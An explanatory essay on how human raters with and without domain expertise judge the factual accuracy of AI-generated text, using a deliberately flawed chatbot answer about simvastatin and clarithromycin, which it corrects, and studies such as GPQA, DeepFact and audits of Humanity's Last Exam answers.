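# Rating the accuracy of AI output without the expertise to check it

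## What raters are asked to judge and what it takes to judge it

Companies and researchers who build AI systems that write text need to know how often the text is wrong. They learn much of this from raters, whom many papers call annotators, who read the output and record a verdict on it. Developers use these verdicts to compare systems, train new ones and test the automatic checkers that now do part of the work. Rating is easy enough when the rater knows the subject. But the output is often about medicine or tax law, and the rater either has no training in the field (a lay rater) or is trained in the broad field but not in the specific question (a near-expert).

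Take an invented case. Someone who uses simvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug of the statin family, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to start clarithromycin, an antibiotic of the macrolide family. The chatbot replies:

1. Clarithromycin raises blood levels of simvastatin.
2. It does so by inhibiting the enzyme CYP2D6.
3. Patients on simvastatin must therefore not take any macrolide antibiotic.
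4. Muscle damage occurs in 3.7% of patients who take both drugs.

The opening sentence is true, but the enzyme is the wrong one, the warning about macrolides is too broad, and the percentage is made up. The true sentence has the same tone as the others. A rater deciding whether this answer is accurate first needs to know what "accurate" means, because rating projects use the word for at least three standards.

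### Faithfulness, factual accuracy and attribution

Faithfulness is whether an output says only what a given source supports. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a set of guidelines for rating long summaries, adopts a definition under which a statement is an error, even if it is true, when it contradicts the source or the source does not state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Factual accuracy is whether an output is true of the world, regardless of what any given source says. Attribution is whether the source cited for a statement supports that statement.

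An output can pass one of these and fail another:

- "Clarithromycin inhibits CYP2D6", in a summary of a leaflet that contains the same mistake, is faithful and false.
- "Simvastatin won US approval in 1991", in a summary of a leaflet that gives no date, is true and unfaithful.
- "Clarithromycin raises blood levels of simvastatin", with a citation to an article on grapefruit juice, is true and fails on attribution.

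A summary of two documents can also be faithful, containing only what the documents support, but have faulty attribution because it cites the wrong one. Usage of the term "attribution" varies, though. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) uses it to mean whether a text can be traced to sources at all, with or without citations, and treats citation quality separately. Under either usage, neither a good nor a bad result establishes whether the text is true. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic scoring methods, notes that an answer can be correct even when its citations fail to support it.

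Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned attribution into a test that a rater can apply. A statement s passes if an ordinary reader of the source passage P would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". They deliberately make no judgment on whether P is right, and leave the quality of the source to a separate rating. Their example is a chatbot's remark about George Harrison, "he was 25 years old", which in context means that he was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The paragraph offered as evidence does not state his age, but the remark passes because a reader can work it out from his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release date in November 1968. Even this narrow test therefore requires some inference, and an ordinary reader's ability to draw inferences from a paragraph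 about a Beatle is weak evidence that the same reader can do so from a paragraph about enzymes.

The most exact statement of the difference between faithfulness and factual accuracy comes from Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, who studied short factual questions that come with a reference answer. Write R for the reference and c for any single claim in the system's answer. Then:

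- the answer is unfaithful if, for some c, R ⊭ c (the reference does not support c);
- the answer is factually wrong if, for some c, either R ⊨ ¬c (the reference contradicts c), or c is a specific, checkable statement and is false.

The two rules lead to the same verdict on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. The verdicts differ when a correct answer has a true detail added. For example, if the question is what color a clear sky is and the reference answer is "blue", then "blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is unfaithful to the reference but factually correct.

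The rule for what counts as an error can strongly affect ratings. Valjakka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge the same 300 answers from a smaller model twice, with different prompts, and compared its verdicts on factual accuracy with a human rater's. When the prompt defined an error as anything the reference did not support, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 answers that the human had passed. When told to look for contradictions and false details, it flagged only 40 such answers, but now also missed 17 that the human had failed.

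### From instructions to gold label

Raters start with written instructions on which standard applies, what counts as an error and where they may look. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the human raters followed a fixed order: they read the question, picked out the checkable details in the answer (names, dates, numbers, places), read the reference and then looked for contradictions. If the reference did not settle a detail, they could search Wikipedia and the wider web. They could also use AI tools for support, but never as the only basis for a verdict. A reply such as "I am not sure" passed because it contained no false claim.

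Some projects ask raters to judge the whole output, while others ask them to judge each claim, meaning a single statement checked by itself. Krishna and colleagues found that 37 of 44 papers in which people rated long summaries used whole-summary judgments. They compared the two methods on 120 summaries, with three raters for each. Whole-summary raters gave a single score. Claim-level raters gave a yes or no to each clause, and the share of yes verdicts became the score. On a 100-point scale, the spread between raters (the standard deviation) fell from 14.0 with whole-summary ratings to 7.8 with claim-level ratings on average, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories. Judging smaller units makes raters more consistent with one another, but not necessarily more accurate.

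Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove context and break the links between sentences. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark it false, although the original sentence was true. They hold that missing context matters when restoring it would change the verdict. In the drug answer, "It does so by inhibiting the enzyme CYP2D6" cannot stand alone, so whoever does the splitting has to write in the two drugs and the rise in blood levels. The "therefore" in the macrolide sentence is harder to keep. Once that sentence is a separate claim, a rater can check whether the advice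 is right, but nobody checks whether it follows from the sentences before it.

The rater then marks each claim, usually as supported or refuted by the evidence, or as "unverifiable" if the search found neither support nor refutation. A further rule combines these verdicts into a score for the answer. Valjakka and colleagues use a rule that fails the whole answer for one false detail, so the wrong enzyme is enough to fail the reply about clarithromycin. Krishna and colleagues average the verdicts, so the same reply scores 0.25 if only its opening sentence passes.

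Finally, somebody's verdict becomes the gold label, which researchers treat as correct when they score other raters or systems. Gold labels can be less reliable than the name suggests. For the 900 answers in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the gold labels were one person's verdicts. A second person independently rated 300 of the answers to check reliability, and the two agreed on 271, or 90.3%. The researchers state that the labels are not free of error.

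A figure such as 90.3% is hard to read by itself, because two raters who call nearly everything accurate will match most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the usual remedy, takes out the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two raters would match if each kept the same proportion of verdicts but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters judge 100 claims, each marks 90 accurate and 10 inaccurate, and they match on 90. By chance they would both say "accurate" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the claims and both say "inaccurate" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The two raters in the study by Valjakka and colleagues matched at almost the same rate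 but reached a kappa of 0.808, because their verdicts split far more evenly between right and wrong. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.50. Kappa measures only whether raters agree, not whether they are correct, so two lay raters who fall for the same plausible error raise their kappa.

### Where expertise comes in

To judge a claim soundly, a rater has to understand it, find relevant evidence and interpret that evidence. Rashkin and colleagues make understanding a separate step in their procedure. Raters first say whether they can make sense of a statement, and go on to the source only if they can. Finding and interpreting evidence are usually treated as one step. The drug answer shows why it helps to separate them, since a lay rater would have trouble at a different step in each of its faulty sentences.

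The natural document to check the answer against is the official US label for Zocor, a brand of simvastatin, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, in the revision of August 2023, list clarithromycin as a strong inhibitor of the enzyme CYP3A4 and warn that such inhibitors increase the body's exposure to simvastatin. That supports the answer's opening sentence, and a lay rater with the label open would probably pass it for good reasons. Checking a number takes a little more work. The label's table of measured interactions has no row for clarithromycin, only a footnote pointing to the results for some similar drugs as a possible guide. The FDA's *Reference for examples of clinical index inhibitors for P450‐mediated metabolisms* gives a figure of 9.96 in a column headed "AUCR". A pharmacist reads this as a tenfold rise in total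 exposure to the drug over time, but a lay rater has to look up the heading first.

Most people won't recognize "CYP2D6" as the name of an enzyme. The enzyme is real, and many drugs inhibit it. The FDA's online table of interacting drugs lists the antidepressants fluoxetine and paroxetine as strong inhibitors. A rater who searches only for the enzyme will find that it exists and that drugs block it, and may stop there. The mistake is easy to catch for anyone who knows to look up which enzyme breaks down simvastatin. The FDA label gives CYP3A4, and a rater needs no biochemistry to see that the two codes differ. The online table also supports this correction but is harder to interpret. It lists clarithromycin as a strong inhibitor of "3A", which the rater has to recognize as a broader name for the label's CYP3A4. It has no CYP2D6 entry for clarithromycin, but the FDA warns that the table is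 not comprehensive, so the missing entry alone doesn't show that clarithromycin leaves CYP2D6 unaffected.

A lay rater can understand the phrase "any macrolide antibiotic" but may misinterpret the drug label when checking it. The FDA label's list of contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient must not take the drug, includes strong CYP3A4 inhibitors and gives "select azole anti-fungals, macrolide antibiotics, anti-viral medications, and nefazodone" as examples. A rater who reads "select" as applying only to the anti-fungals will find macrolides on the list and mark the sentence as accurate. However, a table further down the label lists "select macrolide antibiotics", with erythromycin and clarithromycin as examples. The important exception is azithromycin. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, it does not inhibit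 CYP3A4 and patients can take it with statins, although there have been rare reports of muscle breakdown. A pharmacist who saw the word "any" would check for azithromycin, but a lay rater who has found an official document that seems to agree with the claim has no reason to keep looking.

More reading can make matters worse for a lay rater, because two official pages can seem to contradict each other. The label lists erythromycin as a strong inhibitor, while the FDA's online table lists it as moderate. In the table, "strong" means at least a fivefold rise in exposure to a sensitive drug. According to the FDA's reference list, erythromycin raises exposure to simvastatin 6.22-fold, which is above that threshold, and exposure to the sedative midazolam 4.99-fold, which is just below it. An expert can see that the classification doesn't change the advice, since the label and the British guidance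 both rule out taking erythromycin with simvastatin.

The 3.7% figure is the hardest of the four to check, though it looks the easiest. In trials covering 24,747 patients, with a median follow-up of four years, the FDA label reports muscle disease in about 0.03%, 0.08% and 0.61% of those on 20, 40 and 80 milligrams of simvastatin a day. One lay rater might take these numbers as refuting the claim, while another might reason that the antibiotic multiplies the risk and accept 3.7%. Neither conclusion follows, because the figures cover simvastatin users in general, not those also taking clarithromycin, and count only cases in which a blood marker of muscle injury exceeded ten times the normal limit. A longer search might turn up Pharmacy Times' *Statins and Macrolide Antibiotics*, which describes a study of statin users over 65. The study compared more than 75,000 who received clarithromycin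 or erythromycin with about 70,000 who received azithromycin. It seems to fit, but it pools three statins and two antibiotics, and its main outcome is hospital admission for severe muscle breakdown, which is much narrower than "muscle damage". A rater needs expertise to recognize that this study does not settle the claim.

### Lack of expertise, lack of time, lack of access

Raters can also fail for lack of time or sources, whatever their training. A pharmacist with thirty seconds per claim may miss the error about the enzyme, and one who cannot open the label may remember the enzyme but not the trial figures. An employer could supply the extra time or the label in an afternoon. A lay rater with the label, the FDA tables and a whole afternoon still lacks the training to interpret them, and may become more confident in the false claim that patients on simvastatin must avoid every macrolide.

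Papers on rating summaries report the need for expertise and the amount of work as separate problems. In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 13 papers mention that long summaries need expert raters, especially in technical fields such as biomedicine, while 20 describe the work as slow, difficult and expensive, mainly because the texts are long. To test whether raters could save time by judging only some of the clauses, Krishna and colleagues rescored each summary using a random half of the verdicts they had already collected. The new scores put the summaries in nearly the same order as a full rating did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. They offered no similar way to reduce the need for expertise, and hired people with experience of analyzing biomedical articles to rate the biomedical summaries.

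Many experiments nevertheless model a rater who lacks training by taking a capable reader and withholding the text or cutting the reading time. This is convenient because the experimenter can find the right answer by opening the text. The substitution is reasonable for finding evidence, since both kinds of rater depend on what somebody else shows them. It is much weaker for interpretation, because a capable reader knows that something is missing and can generally use the missing passage once it is provided. A lay rater who has read the bracketed list of contraindications does not know that anything is missing, and seeing the same page again will not help.

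## How verdicts differ between lay raters and experts

A lay rater can misread a drug label and still reach the same verdict as a pharmacist. Measuring how often lay and expert verdicts differ requires knowing who did the rating, and published papers are often vague about that.

### What is known about the raters

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on natural language processing (NLP), published between 2018 and 2025. It found that papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks. This figure is high partly because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge, such as judging whether a headline is attractive. Of the other 1,606 tasks, where expertise could matter, 361 (22%) had no expertise reported. That share fell from 34%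 in 2018–2021 to 20% in 2022–2025.

The raters also changed over the same years. Crowdworkers, recruited through online platforms, did 47% of the tasks in the earlier period and 25% in the later one, while the share done by raters with high relevant expertise rose from 19% to 37%. These numbers are approximate. Two people who independently read the same papers chose the same expertise level only 52.1% of the time, mostly because the descriptions were incomplete or ambiguous. The "high" level covers anyone with specialized knowledge relevant to the task, so it does not separate a near-expert from someone who has worked on the exact question.

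Raters labelled as experts can also be no more accurate than other raters. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who had declared expertise in the English language on the recruitment platform scored 68.5%, and the others scored 69.0%. Local students with a background in the subject scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that the platform's wording did not make clear that "expertise" meant training in linguistics.

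### Search without training

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Other experts, who had or were working towards a PhD in the same field as the question, got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Skilled non-experts, who were trained in a different field, got 34% right, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access but no AI assistants.

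With four options per question, blind guessing would score 25%. If each person either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

This gap arose mainly because the non-experts lacked the knowledge to judge which pages were relevant to a question and what followed from them. Lack of time, access or general ability can explain little of it, since they were highly educated and had half an hour and the whole web. A chemistry page may give the general rule for a reaction, but a chemist also knows which exception applies to the molecule in the question. Searching longer finds more pages, but choosing between them takes the training that a non-expert lacks.

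The study's design partly explains the size of the gap. Rein and colleagues wanted questions that a web search could not answer, and paid the writers bonuses when non-experts got them wrong. The 31-point difference therefore indicates how wide the gap can get, but it is a poor estimate for an everyday chatbot answer, in which many claims are as easy to look up as the effect of clarithromycin on simvastatin levels.

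### Near-experts and deep experts

GPQA compared people inside a field with people outside it, but anyone hiring raters for technical work often has a narrower choice, between a near-expert and someone who knows the particular topic. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this choice using reports by deep-research systems, which search the scientific literature and write long answers with citations. The reports came from ScholarQA-CS2, a test in which an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores answers to computer science questions.

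Hwang and colleagues hired five raters through the freelance platform Upwork. Four had PhDs and one had a master's degree; four specialized in computer science and one in mathematics. In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists sorted existing questions into those within, near or outside their expertise. Each then took five questions that were within or near it, 20 in total. In the deep-expert setting, all five raters each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, 25 in total.

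For each question, the rater read three reports and assessed them on four measures:

- answer relevance: how much of the report addresses the question;
- answer recall: how fully the report covers what a good answer needs;
- citation precision: the share of citations that support the claims they accompany;
- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support.

None of these is factual accuracy, although the citation measures are forms of attribution. Hwang and colleagues then compared the reports in pairs, 60 in the near-expert setting and 75 in the deep-expert setting. A rater and the judge agreed on a pair if they favored the same report or both had a tie. The correlations below are Kendall's tau-b, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

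| Measure | Agreement, near-expert | Agreement, deep-expert | Correlation, near-expert | Correlation, deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Average of the four scores | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

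The AI judge's scores correlated better with the near-experts' scores than with the deep experts' on every measure. The agreement percentages are less consistent, and on relevance the judge clearly agreed more often with the deep experts. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet reproduce a specialist's assessment. If they are right, good agreement between an AI judge and near-experts is weak evidence that a specialist would agree with either.

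In a follow-up, the researchers picked the ten questions with the most disagreement from each setting and showed the raters 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had disagreed about. The raters also saw the judge's reasoning where available. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. In both settings they kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective (p = 0.004). Nobody established which verdicts were right, so a near-expert who switched after reading a good explanation may have been right to do so.

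Samples this small can suggest a direction for larger studies but cannot measure the effect of expertise. Agreement differs most on relevance, with 26 of 60 pairs in one setting and 41 of 75 in the other. Even if every pair were independent, the difference of about 11 percentage points would have a standard error of nearly 9, so chance could easily produce it. The pairs are not independent, because three come from each question and all come from the same few people. The differences on the other measures are no more reliable. The p-value for switching has a similar weakness, since the 151 disagreements come from 20 questions and at most five raters.

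The settings differed in more than expertise. The deep experts judged answers to questions they had written themselves, the mathematician took part only in that setting, and one of the systems that wrote the reports was different. But the four computer scientists worked in both settings, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain much.

Even experts often disagreed with one another on this material. Hwang and colleagues had two raters rank reports by overall preference for each of 200 randomly assigned questions, and the two agreed on 55.0% of pairs. Some of the disagreement over citations arose because raters chose which claims to check and often chose different ones from the judge. In a separate test, 15 researchers checked 80 preselected claims and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the researcher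 was stricter than the judge.

### Scientific definitions

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2022 evaluation by August and colleagues of 300 AI-written definitions, produced by three systems for 50 scientific terms. It was part of ReproNLP, a project in which research teams repeat earlier human evaluations. Two PhD students in psychology judged whether each definition contained a factual error and, if so, how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 4. They were told to search the internet when they did not know. Two medical students also rated the 174 medical definitions, and a physics student and a PhD-level physicist rated the 42 on physics.

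The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.

| Raters | Definitions | Both found an error | At least one found an error | Alpha, error or no error | Alpha, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 300 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Psychology PhD students | 300 | 54.0% | 78.0% | 0.466 | 0.132 |
| Medical students | 174 | 58.6% | 73.0% | 0.682 | 0.507 |
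| Physics student and physicist | 42 | 92.9% | 95.2% | 0.790 | 0.369 |

Florescu and colleagues infer that domain experts agree more easily on whether a definition is wrong, and recommend that only experts evaluate such texts. The numbers fit that view but do not isolate the effect of expertise. The psychology students' alpha covers all 300 definitions, and the researchers do not report it separately for medicine and physics. The medical definitions may simply have contained more obvious errors than the rest.

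The physics result is especially fragile. The percentages imply that the two raters both found an error in 39 definitions, both found none in two, and disagreed on one. If one rater had found an error in one of the two definitions that both passed, alpha would have fallen from 0.79 to about 0.48. The 42 definitions also cover only seven terms, because the systems produced six definitions for each.

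The psychology students' disagreements may owe as much to haste as to lack of training. They reported spending about three hours on the task, or 36 seconds per definition, and searched the internet only sometimes, for terms in biology and chemistry.

Changing the raters greatly changed the comparison between systems. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16% of definitions from the best system, 33% from the next and 67% from the worst. The psychology students' figures for the same systems were 57%, 51% and 54%. A developer could have picked a clear winner from the original verdicts but would have had almost no basis for choosing from the new ones. It is hard to say which set was more accurate, because the original raters were authors of the paper and neither study scored its raters against known answers.

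### Better text and subtler errors

The definitions came from systems that made many errors, some of them easy to spot. Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argues in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023) that lay rating becomes less useful as AI text improves. Anyone can see that a sentence is garbled or contradicts the one before it. Without such mistakes, the remaining problems are subtler, and fluent prose may mislead lay readers about them.

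Reiter's evidence is a study he co-wrote, *Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023). Nine lay people and nine experts in motivational interviewing, a counseling method, judged "reflections", in which a therapist restates what a client has said. They decided whether each reflection was coherent and consistent with the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote 107 of the reflections, and its stronger successor, GPT-3, wrote 133. Three lay people and three experts judged each one, so each group gave it a score from 0 to 3. The correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.74 for GPT-2 and 0.44 for GPT-3.

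This drop fits Reiter's argument, but it does not show that fluent text fooled the lay raters, because they were stricter than the experts. Lay raters called 65% of GPT-3's reflections coherent, compared with 82% for experts. Much of the difference came from the label "parroting", which means repeating the client's words unnaturally. Lay raters used it 19% of the time and experts 7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that restating what a client said can sound repetitive to a lay person but be good practice to a therapist. Raters who lack expertise can therefore reject good output as well as accept bad output.

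Part of the drop may also be a statistical effect. A correlation tends to be weaker when ratings vary little, and the experts now thought most of the reflections were fine. They also disagreed about the exceptions. When at least one expert called a GPT-3 reflection incoherent, at least two of the three did so only a quarter of the time. Even an excellent lay rater could not closely match the ratings of a panel that disagreed so much about which texts were bad.

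Wu and colleagues also mixed 15 reflections by real therapists in with the AI text. Lay raters called these coherent 84% of the time when the surrounding text came from GPT-2 but only 60% of the time when it came from GPT-3. The experts' figure fell from 82% to 73%, a change too small to rule out chance. Lay raters seem to have judged the therapists' reflections partly by comparison with the AI text around them.

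Wu and colleagues read these results more favorably than Reiter does, concluding that lay people can be trusted to judge coherence. They also cite work on summaries, stories and machine translation that found considerable gaps between crowdworkers and experts. Freitag and colleagues, who conducted the translation study, found that automatic scores tracked expert judgment better than crowdworkers' ratings did.

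The counseling study does not show whether the same happens with factual accuracy, because its raters judged how well a reply fit a conversation they could read. Reiter's reasoning is arguably stronger for facts. The drug answer has no garbled sentence or contradiction to alert a lay rater, who would have to spot the wrong enzyme from the content alone.

Reiter does not think every subject needs expert raters. A 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts used both lay people and experts and, by Reiter's account, did not find a huge difference between them. Reiter believes others have seen the same in similar "semi-technical" fields. The evaluation was part of Reiter and Belz's *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, which examined whether automatic scores match human judgments of computer-generated text. A likely reason for the small difference is that forecasts describe things most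 adults already understand, such as wind and rain. But this is one example from a time when computer-generated text was much simpler, and it is weak evidence that lay raters would catch a subtle error in a fluent forecast.

### When the gap is large or small

The amount of specialist knowledge needed to interpret the evidence appears to matter more than the subject. Lay raters can do nearly as well as experts when they have the evidence and can understand it with ordinary knowledge. They do much worse when, as in GPQA, they can find relevant pages but can't work out what follows from them. Even in medicine, one study of claims found little effect of expertise.

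When most claims are easy, overall accuracy can hide a large gap between lay raters and experts. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims are easy, and that both groups judge 95% of these correctly. On the ten hard claims, experts are right 80% of the time and lay raters 40%. Overall accuracy is then 93.5% for experts and 89.5% for lay raters, a difference of only four points, compared with forty on the hard claims. Lay ratings might still be accurate enough to compare two systems with very different error rates, but not for a hospital trying to catch rare dangerous errors, which may well be among the hard claims.

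The comparison also depends on whether the experts' knowledge covers the question and on what they have to decide. A dermatologist is a medical expert but may know little more than a careful lay reader about how statins interact with antibiotics. Expertise may also help less with fine distinctions. In physics, for example, the two raters almost always agreed on whether a definition was wrong but often differed on how serious the error was. When a lay rater and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong, since PhD-level specialists in *DeepFact* (2026) correctly judged only 60.8% of difficult claims in their own fields.

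## How far experts' verdicts can stand as the truth

Researchers can replace lay raters who misread drug labels with experts and treat the experts' verdicts as ground truth, but they rarely test whether those verdicts are correct. According to *DeepFact*, they usually rely instead on how often experts agree with one another.

### Specialists and hidden test items

*DeepFact* tested experts directly. The researchers recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on topics in which they had published, and deep-research systems answered them with reports. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims from each. The researchers favored claims that were central to a report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

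The researchers already knew the answers to roughly a quarter of the claims, which they used as test items. The students knew that some claims were tests and that full pay depended on passing them, but not which ones.

To make a false item, the researchers took a sentence from a report and altered it to imitate a mistake that AI systems make. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, they swapped two citations, so that each paper got credit for the other's finding. They also changed the share of bacterial cells with a resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300. A report on language learning described persistence as one of several factors behind better listening scores, and they changed it to the main factor. This method requires little expertise, because the researchers only have to confirm that the change introduced an error. For the true items, they chose narrow claims with a citation.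 An AI model checked that the cited source supported the claim, and a person confirmed it.

The students judged 87 of the 143 test items (60.8%) correctly. Only 23 of the items were true and 120 were false, so anyone who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would have scored 84%. Such a rater would be useless in practice, so the students' lower score doesn't make their verdicts worthless. Because most items were false, the score depends mainly on how often the students caught false claims. They got 56 items wrong, and only 23 items were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims, or 28%.

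The same students might score higher on a more natural mix of true and false claims. Of the claims the researchers had not altered, 27% turned out to be unsupported. Suppose the students correctly judged 18 of the 23 true claims and 69 of the 120 false ones, which matches their actual total of 87. At the same success rates, they would score about 73% on a set in which 27% of claims are false. The published figure is a better guide to how well specialists catch planted errors than to how often they judge ordinary claims correctly.

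Catching the planted errors takes diligence as well as knowledge. A rater has to open the papers to catch a swapped citation, and a specialist who knows both findings are real may not bother. In a pilot study, the researchers saw attention fall over long sessions, and a single difficult claim could take hours to resolve. More time might have raised the score, though the study did not test this.

### Better judgment or deference to the AI

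The researchers then had the students revise their verdicts with help from AI in three more rounds, which the paper numbers two to four because it counts the unaided round as the first. In each, an AI checker judged the same claims. Where its verdict differed from the current one, the student read its reasons and evidence and decided whether to change. The researchers used a stronger checker each time and did not tell the students how good it was. The score rose from 60.8% unaided to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

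If the students had simply adopted the AI's verdicts, they would have scored the same as the AI. The researchers published a breakdown of the test items whose totals match the first AI round. Converted from percentages to numbers of items, it is as follows:

| Student's verdict before review | AI's verdict | Student right after review | Student wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
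| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The AI was right on 104 items (72.7%), while the students were right on 115 after reading its reasons. The students initially disagreed with the AI on 63 items. They ended up right on 51 of these, compared with 40 if they had always deferred to the AI and 23 if they had never changed their minds. This is good evidence that they weighed the arguments. But they corrected none of the 16 mistakes they shared with the AI, and they had little reason to try, since the procedure calls for a review only where the verdicts differ.

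The later gains are harder to interpret. A student who always followed a checker that was right nine times in ten would score about 90% without judging anything. No comparison group rechecked the claims without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. When the researchers gave AI systems the same reviewing job, they also ended up more accurate than the system whose verdicts they reviewed. Comparing two reasoned verdicts may therefore help whether or not the reviewer is a human specialist. The lopsided mixture matters here too, since a rater who marked everything "unsupported" would get only ten fewer items right than one who scored 90.9%.

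Better labels are useful even if some of the improvement comes from deference to the AI. But they may also inherit the AI's mistakes, which would make a similar AI system look more accurate than it is when researchers score it against them. The *DeepFact* researchers plan to keep monitoring accuracy on the hidden items and to bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

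### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A widely used AI test has had similar trouble with its gold labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions that specialists wrote across dozens of subjects. Writers could submit a question only after showing that leading AI models failed it. Expert reviewers then rated the question, but they did not have to verify the writer's full explanation of the answer if that would take more than five minutes.

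Choosing questions that AI models fail also favors questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail it. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. If the models get 80% of the 950 sound questions right, the other 190 are kept. If they match the wrong official answer only 5% of the time, about 48 of the flawed questions are kept too. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to 20% before any reviewer sees them, and a five-minute review may not remove many.

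FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions with one of its own agents and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (plus or minus 3.7 points) and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

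The examples quoted in bohaska's *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) differ in kind. One question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials but requiring ampules to be used immediately, and an independent expert agreed. The official answer looks like an ordinary error, perhaps from misreading a regulator's slide. Another official answer was that adult snakeflies feed on nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this, which is a weaker reason to reject an answer because a search can miss a paper.

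The disagreement over a third question, which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, was largely about definitions. The official answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not be chemically "noble", and does not appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then re-examined all 2,500 questions. They combined outside experts' reviews with repeated attempts by AI models to solve each question, and their own experts made the final decision. Two teams independently proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable.

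| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree, and one dissenter is not enough | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues, looser rule | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Whether the question was usable as published | 668 accepted, 1,143 revised, 689 left uncertain |

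Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as disputed. When Phan and colleagues required only one objection, their estimate rose to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Requiring only one objection can raise the estimate substantially even if every answer is correct. If three reviewers each independently object to 5% of sound answers, at least one of them will object to 14%, but two or more will object to fewer than 1%. But a lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the topic, and requiring a second objection would then miss a real error.

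The audits also checked different things. FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research, while Phan and colleagues asked whether experts disagreed with the answer. FutureHouse's margin of error of 3.7 points covers only statistical uncertainty, not the chance that its agent or experts misread the literature. Both groups had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse sells or promotes a way to search papers and Phan and colleagues built the test. The evidence still points to a serious problem, with somewhere between a sixth and a third of the biology and chemistry answers open to challenge.

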